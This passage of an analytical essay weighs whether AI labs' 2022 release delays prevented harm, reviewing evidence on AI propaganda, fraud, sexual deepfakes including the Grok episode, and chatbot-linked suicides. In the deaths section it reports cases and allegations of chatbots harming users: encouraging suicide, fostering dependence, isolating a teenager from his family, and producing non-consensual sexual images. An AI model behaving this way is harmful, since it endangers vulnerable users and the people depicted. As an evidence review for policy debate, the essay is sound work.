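Anthropic may not have been able to launch a large public service in 2022 even if it had wanted to, since it had roughly 50 employees when it made the decision. In March 2023 a spokesperson said the company had been investing for several months in the infrastructure it needed to serve its models, according to beSpacific's *Anthropic launches Claude, a chatbot to rival OpenAI’s ChatGPT*. *Introducing Claude* (2023) says the company spent a few months testing the model with partners such as Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo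 before offering it more widely on 14 March. This doesn't contradict Amodei, since a company that has decided to wait has little reason to build capacity early, but he may not have been choosing between a full public launch and none at all.

A more damaging possibility is that news of Claude leaked to OpenAI. In an online discussion of Anthropic's 2023 statement, one commenter suggested that OpenAI developed ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. The commenter cited no witness or document and put the chance of this at only about 30%. Even if it were true, Anthropic's plan would have failed, but its stated motive could still have been sincere. Another participant replied that a leak to a competitor speeds up AI development less than a publicised launch does, and that OpenAI made the decision to launch ChatGPT.

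### GPT-3 and DALL·E 2

OpenAI's delays were different because it gave some people early access to its models but limited how many. When it launched the GPT-3 API in June 2020, it gave three reasons for offering an API instead of publishing the model's parameters. Selling access would help pay for its research, few others could afford to run such a large model, and it could respond if people misused the system. Only the last reason concerned public harm. OpenAI credited better safeguards when it dropped the waitlist 17 months later, which is consistent with the waitlist having been meant to prevent misuse. But the waitlist also limited demand for a model that was expensive to run, and OpenAI's public explanation doesn't establish which of these was the reason for it.

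The 2022 preview of DALL·E 2 is better evidence of concern about misuse, because OpenAI's safeguards addressed particular abuses. OpenAI removed the most explicit pictures from the training data and prohibited users from making sexual, violent or political images. It tried to stop the model from producing realistic faces of real people, including public figures. It also asked early users not to share any realistic picture with a face in it, even if the person didn't exist. The preview allowed OpenAI to watch how people behaved under these rules.

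OpenAI relaxed its limits on DALL·E 2 in stages. In July 2022 it invited many more people from the waitlist and began charging for extra images. In September it let users upload and edit photographs of faces, citing improvements to its safeguards, and later that month it opened DALL·E 2 to everyone. This sequence supports OpenAI's explanation that it was waiting for its filters to improve. Competition could have hurried the last step, since Stability AI had released Stable Diffusion a month earlier, but it would not explain why OpenAI had restricted faces.

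### How much of this was caution about public harm

DALL·E 2 is the clearest case of caution on the public's behalf, because OpenAI named the abuses it feared, made rules against them and loosened the rules as its filters improved. Imagen and Parti come next, because their developers described the harms they feared before Google had any embarrassing delay to excuse, though both were research projects some way from becoming products. MusicLM's developers were mostly concerned about a narrower group, the musicians whose work the model might copy. Fear of misuse was one of several reasons for holding back GPT-3, and the others were commercial. LaMDA is the weakest case. Google had sound safety reasons to keep working on it, but by the end of 2022 its leaders were also telling staff that the company's reputation was at stake.

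The reason for Claude's delay is the hardest to classify. Anthropic says it was worried about the public, but it feared harm from other companies' later, more powerful models. Critics point to the absence of notable incidents after chatbots became available. That addresses the concerns of OpenAI and the makers of Google's image models, but not Anthropic's, because what people did with the chatbots of 2022 and 2023 cannot show whether an earlier launch would have started the race sooner.

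## What counts as a notable incident, and whether the feared misuse of text came

Premise 3 of the critics' argument is that nothing notable happened after developers released comparable models. Whether that is true depends on what people did with those models and on what counts as an incident. As of July 2025, there was no agreed definition of an incident, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

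### Two definitions and two counts

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published definitions of AI incidents and hazards in 2024 after more than 18 months of discussion. According to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, an AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm may be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

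The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit archive built from submitted reports, defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to exclude an event if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system.

The same event can count as an incident under one definition but not the other. In one of the guide's examples, a fraudster clones somebody's voice, and the victim is about to transfer money when a bank employee steps in. The database would record this as an incident, but the OECD would call it a hazard if nobody was harmed. A critic defending premise 3 would probably not count it at all.

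The database also leaves out dangers that nobody has yet seen cause harm, such as a laboratory demonstration that a model can be abused. Its editors classify these as "issues". McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) explained in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* that a backlog of issues had built up in the review queue by December 2022.

The OECD counts AI incidents using news reports. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a commercial service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort roughly 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and neither. The document gives the daily number of incidents and hazards as about 10 in one place and 30 in another. The monitor is likely to treat an article published more than four days after an event as a separate event.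 The total can rise when newspapers assign more reporters to AI, even if AI does no more damage than before.

The AI Incident Database has the same weakness, because editors can record only what somebody has made public. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* reported that the database had collected more than 1,200 incidents since November 2020, including 279 added since the start of 2025, nearly a quarter of the total in less than a year. The faster pace could reflect more harm, but it could also reflect wider use of AI or closer press attention.

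Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to treat such counts as safety rates. They expect wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language reporting to be over-represented, and add that a lack of records does not prove a lack of incidents. Critics of the delays therefore cannot use the number of recorded incidents to prove premise 3, nor can defenders use it to refute the premise. MIT's *Incident View* lets users select cases in which malicious people caused severe harm, which is closer to the subject of the dispute, but a language model assigns the severity scores from the same submitted reports.

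### Three choices that decide the verdict

People can agree that a notable incident must be documented, severe or widespread, and traceable to a released model, and still disagree about particular cases.

People may disagree about how severe the harm must be for an incident to be notable. The database's guide includes the case of Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm that filed an emergency bankruptcy motion containing AI-generated legal errors, so a bad court filing can qualify as an incident even if the lawyers correct it. Premise 3 would be plainly false if such filings were notable, but almost no misuse of a text generator could refute it if only deaths or national emergencies counted. A fair threshold lies between the two, at harm that affects many people or that its victims cannot easily undo.

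People may also disagree about how directly the model must cause the harm. In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the call and hired a magician to make the recording with voice-cloning software. The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million, though a jury later acquitted him of criminal charges.

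An AI system produced the voice, but a good impressionist might have done it too. The call is also weak evidence about the models delayed around 2022. The magician said he had used software from ElevenLabs, a start-up unconnected with OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and the message was short enough for anyone to write.

The last choice is whether many small harms together count as a notable incident. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 AI-generated fake news sites had been identified by 2024. If the AI Incident Database gave each site its own record, it would roughly double in size. But its editors normally treat a coordinated campaign as one incident and file studies of a general pattern as issues, so those sites might add only a few incidents. The low-grade text written for money that worried Jack Clark in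 2024 can also be widespread without producing any single event that makes the news.

### What people did with GPT-3, and what it could do

OpenAI's March 2022 review, which covered hundreds of misusers, is the best early record of what people did with GPT-3. OpenAI had first designed its rules and detection tools to catch misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, its code-writing model. It then found problems it had not foreseen or had not expected to be so common, such as the medical spam. OpenAI did not say what share of the misuse was propaganda.

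The wrong forecast led to at least one ineffective safeguard. OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's output because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study later found these limits had little effect on how often people broke the rules. OpenAI came to believe that short posts promoting misleading content could be the greater risk.

Somebody may have bought a useless medicine because of a GPT-3 advertisement, but the review identifies no victims.

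GPT-3 was nevertheless capable of what OpenAI feared. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) compared its writing with six real articles from covert campaigns that Iran or Russia probably backed. For each topic, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two stating the original article's main point and three propaganda articles on other subjects as examples of style, then had it write three articles.

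In December 2021 the researchers surveyed 8,221 American adults. They first asked each person about the claims in four of the six topics without showing any article, as a control. Each person then read an article on each of the other two topics and answered questions about those claims. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border.

| What people read about the topic | Share who agreed with its claim |
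|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, all 18 | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles, from prompts edited by a fluent English speaker | 46.4% |
| The most persuasive GPT-3 article on each topic, from edited prompts | 52.7% |

With a little human help, GPT-3 was about as persuasive as the people whose work it imitated. The last row somewhat overstates its persuasiveness, because the researchers chose the best articles after seeing how readers had responded. A propagandist would have to guess which articles would work, or pay to test them.

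The experiment also did not test the hardest part of propaganda, getting people to read it, because the researchers showed the articles to respondents who had agreed to take a survey. Goldstein and colleagues measured agreement during the survey, so the results do not show how long the effect lasted. They thought the danger might be greater than their estimate, since later models would write better and a campaign could expose people to many articles rather than one.

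Short posts were at least as easy to fake. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes an earlier experiment in which Spitale and colleagues showed tweets to 697 people in five English-speaking countries. The participants could not tell GPT-3's tweets from those of real users. They were also slightly worse at spotting false tweets written by GPT-3 (scoring 0.89) than those written by people (0.92). The difference is small, but it means that a deceiver could use GPT-3 without making false tweets less convincing.

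OpenAI had opened GPT-3 to the public the month before the propaganda survey. OpenAI's fear of propaganda was therefore a reasonable judgement about the model's abilities. Whether propagandists would find those abilities useful is a separate question, and the best evidence comes from a website that switched to AI in 2023.

### The Russian site that switched to AI

DC Weekly looked like an American news site but belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023 its operators mostly copied articles from other outlets word for word. Then they began using a language model to rewrite articles with a chosen slant, and apparently to help select them. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared the site before and after the change, using 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

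After DC Weekly started using AI, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before AI, and it covered a wider range of subjects. The researchers had 880 American adults read articles about the war in Ukraine from before or after the change. The newer articles were about as persuasive as the older ones, and readers found the site just as credible. AI seems to have let the operators produce more without losing quality, although Wack and colleagues could not rule out that something else at the site had changed at the same time.

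The site helped spread more than a dozen invented stories. One claimed that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of the US Congress. The case comes close to meeting the test for a notable incident. It is well documented, the lie travelled widely, and one article included a notice stating that GPT-3 had generated it. (Language models often misstate which version they are, so the operators may have used a later OpenAI model.)

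The weak point is that the model may have contributed only indirectly to the harm. The people behind the operation crafted the invented stories carefully, and the machine-written articles probably served mainly to make the site look real. An indirect contribution is enough under the OECD's definition, but the database's editors would have to decide whether the yacht story would have spread in much the same way without the rewritten articles. It might have, since the current version of the site had existed since 2021 and its operators had been filling it with copied articles for months.

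### The elections of 2024

Many people expected AI fakes to disrupt the 2024 elections. That December, Narayanan and Kapoor, who had made the careful early case for premise 3, checked this prediction in another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They examined 78 uses of AI that journalists at WIRED had collected from elections around the world. In half of them, nobody had intended to deceive. For the deceptive ones, they judged that people could have made similar fakes cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the fact-checked misinformation on its platforms during that year's major elections.

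These findings support the critics more strongly on pictures and recordings than on text. Journalists notice a fake video of a candidate because it looks or sounds wrong, or because the candidate denies it. A machine-written article or comment may give no such sign, so a collection of known fakes will miss much of the kind of misuse OpenAI had feared since GPT-2.

OpenAI could see some of that hidden text because people had produced it on its servers. By October 2024 it had disrupted more than 20 attempts to misuse its models, some of which targeted elections in the United States, Rwanda, India and the European Union, according to Straight Arrow News' *OpenAI: Cyber actors exploiting ChatGPT to influence elections* (2024). In one case, an Iranian operation used ChatGPT to write long articles and comments about the American election. Propagandists had therefore adopted the technology, but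 these attempts are not evidence that it won them votes.

### Propaganda reaches the public in 2026

For two years, the campaigns OpenAI caught had little success. The company rates them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. In May 2024 it reported five operations, from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, and none scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). In 2026 it placed a Russian-linked think tank at the low end of level 3, meaning it had used several platforms and shown some signs of reaching real audiences, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* still called its reach modest.

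In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian campaign it called Dark Clark, which OpenAI rated 5, and an Iranian one it called Bogus Bylines, which OpenAI rated 4. They were the first high-impact campaigns OpenAI had reported, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*.

The Russian operators ran a research centre in Latin America under the name of an invented director, Mia Clark. They mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. They spread a fake recording of Ukraine's consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, they released another fake recording, in which a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government had to deny the claim.

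The Iranian operators invented at least seven journalists and offered editors articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found almost 100 of these articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that one outlet had nearly 2 million followers on Facebook, but that the operation's own social media comments attracted few responses.

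The Russian campaign is the strongest evidence that the propaganda feared in 2019 eventually appeared. A false report that a capital city is about to lose its water can cause harm, especially during unrest. However, people did much of the work. The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents, scripts for recordings and reports to their superiors. Local staff, who apparently did not know who employed them, produced most of the centre's research. OpenAI wrote that the two operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making parts of the work easier.

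The Breakout Scale also measures how far a message spread, not how many people believed it. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign propaganda, but considers it an open question whether the campaigns change public opinion. OpenAI assigned the scores itself, and it has some reason both to stress threats it has stopped and to play down what people achieve with its product.

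Little of this harm can be traced to the models that labs delayed around 2022. DC Weekly is the clearest link, and even there OpenAI had dropped GPT-3's waitlist nearly two years before the site began using AI. The later campaigns used ChatGPT, which OpenAI had never held back, and by 2026 its models were far more capable than the one it launched with in 2022. DiResta writes that Iranian state propagandists have also used Claude to draft doctrine for their influence campaigns. Anthropic has replaced the model many times since 2022, so this isn't evidence of how much the 2022 version would have helped them.

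### Spam, phishing and malware

Fraud is harder to judge than propaganda because each case is small and few victims know who or what wrote the message. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that since February 2024 the company had disrupted more than 40 networks that misused its models, including for scams, malicious hacking and influence operations. Its investigators, quoted by CyberScoop, repeatedly found people "building AI into their existing workflows". Most of the hacking involved familiar tasks, such as developing malware, researching targets and writing more convincing phishing emails.

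The scams and influence operations in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) all used AI-generated content, but their results varied widely. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that writing false text was never the hard part of deceiving people.

Email intercepted by security companies provides better evidence of how much spam machines write. In June 2025, researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago, working with the security firm Barracuda, estimated that by April of that year AI was writing 51% of the spam in their sample. The share was only 14% for attacks in which a criminal impersonates a colleague or manager to obtain money. The senders seemed to use AI more to polish their English than to try new tricks. The sample included only messages that Barracuda's filters had caught, so it does not show whether AI helped spammers reach more people.

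A 2024 experiment gives more reason for concern about targeted fraud. Heiding and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers. An AI system that researched each person and wrote a tailored message got 54% of its targets to click on a link. Human experts did equally well, while a generic phishing email got 12%. AI can therefore do cheaply what used to take an expert's time. But the experiment used models from 2024 and measured clicks, not financial losses.

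Nobody can say what share of AI-written fraud came from the models delayed around 2022. The Barracuda researchers could estimate whether AI had written an email, but not which model. The only direct evidence about GPT-3 is OpenAI's 2022 review, which mentions medical spam but not how much of it reached anyone. There is even less evidence about malware. OpenAI had prepared for people to use Codex to write it, but gave no example of this in the review. The far more serious cyberattacks of 2026 involved much stronger models.

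### What nobody would have noticed

In 2023 Narayanan and Kapoor thought serious misuse would probably be reported. The DC Weekly case partly supports this view. The BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed the site in December 2023, less than three months after its operators began using AI. But the researchers could date the change and identify the model partly because the operators had published some of the model's notes along with the articles. The notes included a statement that one article took a cynical tone about the US government, NATO and American politicians. Only a small number of articles contained such mistakes, and proofreading would have left the researchers much less evidence.

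Fact-checkers and governments had responded to some of the false stories in the Russian campaign in Latin America before OpenAI published its report, but the campaign's origin was not visible. Huo (2026) reported in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that the operators' use of ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses helped link the campaign to Russia. If the operators had run an open-weights model on their own computers, OpenAI would have had no record of those updates. The same lack of records applies to any misuse of the openly released models that critics cite as having done little harm.

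Other cases came to light through luck. Researchers learned from leaked internal documents that GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company, appeared to be using AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong, according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025). In 2022, OpenAI itself asked what kinds of safety incidents it might still be failing to detect.

The known cases are probably a small and unrepresentative part of the misuse that took place. This matters less for premise 3 than it might seem, because severe harm is much harder to hide than misuse. A propaganda campaign that reaches millions of people will usually provoke fact-checks or denials, so investigators are unlikely to miss it, even if they can't trace it to a model.

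Fraud is the exception. A thousand people who each lose a few hundred dollars to a well-written email may never learn that they had the same attacker, or that a machine wrote the message. Many will not report the loss. If text models released in 2022 and 2023 caused widespread harm that nobody has documented, that harm was most likely fraud.

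## Sexual images and deaths linked to chatbots

Fake sexual images and deaths after long conversations with chatbots are the two most serious challenges to premise 3, that no notable incident followed the release of comparable models. The images are easier to document than fraud, because investigators can count them and the people in them may recognise themselves. After a death, relatives can sometimes read the chat logs.

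### Open image models and child abuse material

Once Stable Diffusion's parameters were public in August 2022, people could run the model without anyone watching and train it further on pictures they chose. Many did so for harmless reasons, such as imitating a style of drawing. Others adapted open models to make sexual images of real people, including children, and shared the adapted models.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and has it removed, saw its first AI-generated examples in the spring of 2023. That was about six months after Andrew Ng judged that Stable Diffusion had so far done "little harm". The foundation's *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023) examined one month's posts on a single dark web forum and found 20,254 AI-generated images. Analysts assessed the 11,108 that seemed most likely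 to be illegal and judged 2,978 criminal under British law.

That was a one-off study. The charity's regular figures come from reports, and each report may cover a web page with many images. The table includes only material realistic enough for British law to treat it like a photograph.

| Period | Reports with realistic AI material | Realistic AI images | Realistic AI videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 42 | None given | None given |
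| 2024 | 193 | About 7,050 | 13 |
| 2025 | 491 | 4,586 | 3,443 |
| January to June 2026 | None given | 6,310 | None given |

The figures for 2023 and most of those for 2024 come from the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated child sexual abuse*, and the number of reports in 2025 comes from its *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The latest count is from bdnews24's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026).

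The trend depends on what is counted. Reports rose by 154% in 2025, but the total number of images and videos rose by only 14%. Still images fell by about a third, so all of that 14% growth came from videos, which were rare the year before. In six months of 2026, the charity found about 40% more still images than in the whole of 2025.

None of these figures measures how much such material exists. The charity can search public websites and dark web forums but not private chats or an offender's own computer. In 2024 its analysts labelled an image as AI-generated only if its source or embedded data suggested it was, so they probably counted some convincing fakes as photographs. The count may also rise partly because the charity searches more or receives more reports from the public.

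The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity, recorded 449,298 abuse images in 2025, and AI accounted for just 1% of them, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. Critics can argue from this that AI has added little to an enormous existing problem. But the percentage is low partly because there is so much other abuse material, and it doesn't measure the harm to particular people. Offenders have used AI to make new and often more extreme pictures of children whose abuse was photographed years ago. One survivor, whom the charity calls Olivia, is now in her twenties, and offenders still share models trained on pictures of her as a small child. Police may also spend time trying to rescue children who do not exist.

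The evidence links this harm closely to open weights. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that open models remain the "tool of choice" for offenders, who can run them privately and without restrictions. Some dark web forums ban members who try to make such images on hosted services, because the company might identify them. Analysts who examined one forum in December 2025 found 202 adapted models, some of which imitated known victims or child actors.

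### Schools

People outside hidden forums also make these images. "Nudify" apps turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, and children have used them on their classmates. In Spain in 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims, and 11 boys had helped make or circulate the pictures. In Romania, a high school student made fake nudes of 11 classmates.

South Korea had a much larger crisis in 2024. According to the Internet Watch Foundation, organised groups on the messaging app Telegram circulated thousands of fake sexual images of people from more than 200 institutions, including schools, universities and the military. Teenagers and people in their twenties made up 92% of the victims, and over 80% of the people police arrested were teenagers. The government made it a crime to possess or view such images.

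In Britain, children can ask a service called Report Remove to help take down sexual pictures of themselves. It received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those pictures may have been made with ordinary editing software rather than AI, and a child may not know which was used.

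The models that produced the school images are harder to identify, because a nudify app may look like a hosted service to its users while running an open model. The practice is also older than the models in this dispute, since an app called DeepNude offered fake nudes of women in 2019. That weakens the claim that image models created this harm, but not the claim that they made it cheaper and more common.

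### Grok in January 2026

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. It has an account on the social network X, where users could post a photograph of someone and ask Grok to alter it. On 31 December 2025, Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times article, reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days after Musk's post, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. Many users had asked it to undress women and children or put them in sexual poses.

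The reporters used AI models to sort 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, judged about 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period to be sexualised, which implies about three million in total. It counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as well as those in sexual positions. Both estimates are based only on what the pictures showed, so they don't measure how many of the people in them had agreed to the images.

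The group's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children rests on 101 pictures in that sample. With so few, sampling error alone means the true number could be between roughly 19,000 and 28,000. Tech Policy Press' *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) calls all of these images child sexual abuse material, but some may not qualify, because the group defined "sexualised" more broadly than most laws define abuse. Even so, 101 in a sample of 20,000 is a lot for a mainstream product. The estimate works out to one such image every 41 seconds over 11 days, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

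X restricted Grok's image tool to paying users on 8 January, and the following week said it would block requests for images of real people in revealing clothes. The reporters found that Grok's account then mostly refused to produce images of people in bikinis but still produced images of them in leotards, and that the separate app and website still made sexual images in private.

Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, as the Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) noted. Nine months later, Ofcom was only starting to decide whether X had broken the law, according to Baig's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Baig also cited a Reuters finding that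 Grok was still producing sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented.

The European Commission was still investigating X in December 2026. According to Tech Policy Press, X had by then filed three annual reports on the risks of its service, none of which assessed Grok. An EU ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). According to Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026), providers must now have adequate safeguards before they put a system on the market. A developer whose model can make such images must therefore delay its release until those safeguards are in place.

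The Grok episode is a notable incident because journalists and researchers documented it, it affected a great many people, and the images appeared on Grok's own account. xAI could have stopped the abuse at any time because the model ran on its servers. Hosting a model therefore doesn't make it safe on its own, since the company still has to act. Tech Policy Press cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

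### Had the labs of 2022 feared these images?

OpenAI foresaw that people could use image models to make sexual deepfakes, as its limits on sexual images and realistic faces in DALL·E 2 show. Google's Imagen and Parti teams also worried about harassment and deepfakes. Of the harms the labs described when they held models back, sexual deepfakes have the clearest record of coming true.

The abuse images came largely from open models, however, and the labs' own delayed models did not cause the harm. The best known of the open models, Stable Diffusion, was comparable to DALL·E 2. The images are therefore a direct counterexample to premise 3, since critics cite those same releases to show that nothing went wrong. Grok is weaker evidence about 2022 because a company founded in 2023 released it, and its tool for altering photographs was far easier to use than anything the labs had held back.

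Critics of the delay can still argue that if open weights and a careless host caused the damage, OpenAI might safely have opened DALL·E 2 earlier with its filters in place. But critics who argue this are also defending the filters, and they give up the broader claim that fear of misuse was overstated.

### Three deaths

The cases involving chatbots are harder to judge because suicide rarely has a single cause, whereas investigators can see that a picture is sexual and can often identify who made it. In each of the cases below, what the family says differs from what the company concedes and from what a court has decided.

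In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man in his thirties, whom it called Pierre, had killed himself after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot named Eliza. He had become extremely anxious about climate change. His widow said he would still be alive if not for the chatbot. Eliza was a character on the app Chai. The app's makers told the news site Vice that they had built their model on GPT-J, EleutherAI's open language model. They said it would be wrong to blame EleutherAI, because they had tuned the model themselves to be more emotional and engaging. They also added a message directing distressed users to sources of help. The public evidence consists of the widow's account and the chat logs, and no court has tested it.

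Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024 after months of talking to chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google that October. She alleged that a chatbot playing a character from *Game of Thrones* had drawn her son into an intense, sexualised relationship, and that the company had marketed a dangerous product to children. Character.AI expressed sorrow and added safety features, but contested the claims, arguing that its chatbots' words were speech protected by the US Constitution.

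In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The ruling did not decide whether her allegations were true. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so her case will not establish what caused her son's death. By then, Character.AI had stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

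Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had become his closest confidant, discouraged him from talking to his family and helped him plan his death. They also alleged that OpenAI's systems had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm without anyone stepping in, and that the company had compressed safety testing of GPT-4o, the model he used, into about a week to launch it before a Google product.

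On the day the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. In court it denied causing Adam's death. It said he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken OpenAI's rules by getting around the safeguards. By the end of 2025 no court had decided the case, and seven more lawsuits had alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths or mental health crises.

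### Which models, and who saw it coming

The three deaths involved different kinds of release. The Belgian case is the most directly connected to the critics' argument, because Narayanan and Kapoor had named GPT-J as a freely available model when they argued that misuse had not materialised. A company adapted that open model into a product, and a vulnerable man used the product as intended. Nobody was misusing the model in the sense they meant, so a count of malicious uses would not include his death.

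Setzer's case is the closest thing to evidence about LaMDA, because Shazeer and De Freitas founded Character.AI after Google would not release that chatbot. If the allegations are true, Google had good reason to hesitate, whatever its motives were. But Google might not have offered teenagers romantic role-play, so Character.AI's record is only a rough guide to what would have happened if Google had released LaMDA earlier. Raine used a model that came out in May 2024, so his death is weak evidence about the chatbots of 2022.

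There were some warnings at the time. In October 2020 the French health company Nabla tested GPT-3 as a medical chatbot, and it told a pretend patient that he should kill himself. The LaMDA team warned in early 2022 that people might attribute a personality to such a system and that somebody could exploit this to manipulate them. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and tested it for months before releasing it. The company listed encouragement of self-harm among the model's possible harms.

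Labs, however, said little about emotional dependence when they explained their delays. They mostly worried about malicious people using the models against others. In these cases the person at risk was the user, whom the chatbot had allegedly harmed by being too agreeable. The labs' caution might have reduced this harm, though that wasn't its main purpose.

### What OpenAI's estimate can show

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so these percentages come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

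Neither number shows that ChatGPT caused anyone's crisis. People who are already suicidal may turn to a chatbot because it is free, private and available at night. OpenAI counted what users said during one week. It did not compare those users with similar people who had no chatbot, or track whether they got better or worse. It also warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so small errors in its methods could change the totals substantially.

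The estimate does show how often the safeguards are needed. If ChatGPT responded well to 99% of those 1.2 million users, about 12,000 people a week would still get a bad response at a dangerous moment.

### A few cases among hundreds of millions of users

Critics reply that a handful of deaths, however terrible, is a tiny number beside hundreds of millions of users. The number of users does matter when judging whether the chatbot caused these deaths. Worldwide, about 9 people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 800 million users resembled the world's population, roughly 72,000 would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. Some would have discussed suicide with ChatGPT beforehand, and their families would find the conversations.

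The same arithmetic makes the small number of known cases less reassuring. If chatbots raised the suicide rate among their users by 1%, that would mean about 720 additional deaths a year, and nobody could distinguish them from the other 72,000 by reading news reports. The known cases came to light because relatives searched a phone or computer and then spoke to a journalist or a lawyer. Chatbots may also prevent suicides, and a prevented suicide is even less likely to make the news. When Bethanie Maples and colleagues at Stanford University surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion app that drew on GPT-3, 3% said it had stopped them from acting on suicidal thoughts. Those students had chosen to use the app and were describing their own experience, so their answers are no better proof of benefit than the lawsuits are of harm.

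The defence that harm is rare is much weaker for sexual images. Grok made more than a million of them in nine days, and each one made without consent is a harm, whatever share of users asked for it. Researchers also don't need to work out what would have happened without the model, as they do with a suicide, because the image would not exist.

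## Whether the delay itself prevented harm

Premise 4 of the critics' argument says that if little went wrong after the labs released their models, little would have gone wrong had they released them sooner. The images people made with Stable Diffusion and Grok already undermine the claim that little went wrong with image models, though less harm is on record for text. The inference is also shaky because OpenAI improved its safeguards while it waited. The later record covers the altered versions of DALL·E 2 and GPT-4, so it doesn't show what the public would have done with the originals.

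### What an early release would have added

Whether the delay prevented harm depends on the marginal risk of an early release, the same test OpenAI had applied to each version of GPT-2. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for estimating that risk. The method was designed for models with open weights, and one of its worked examples is fake sexual images of real people.

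1. Identify the threat. Here it is individuals or online groups making images of people they know or of public figures.
2. Describe the existing risk. People had long used Photoshop and face-swapping programs for this, and users of one bot on Telegram had generated more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
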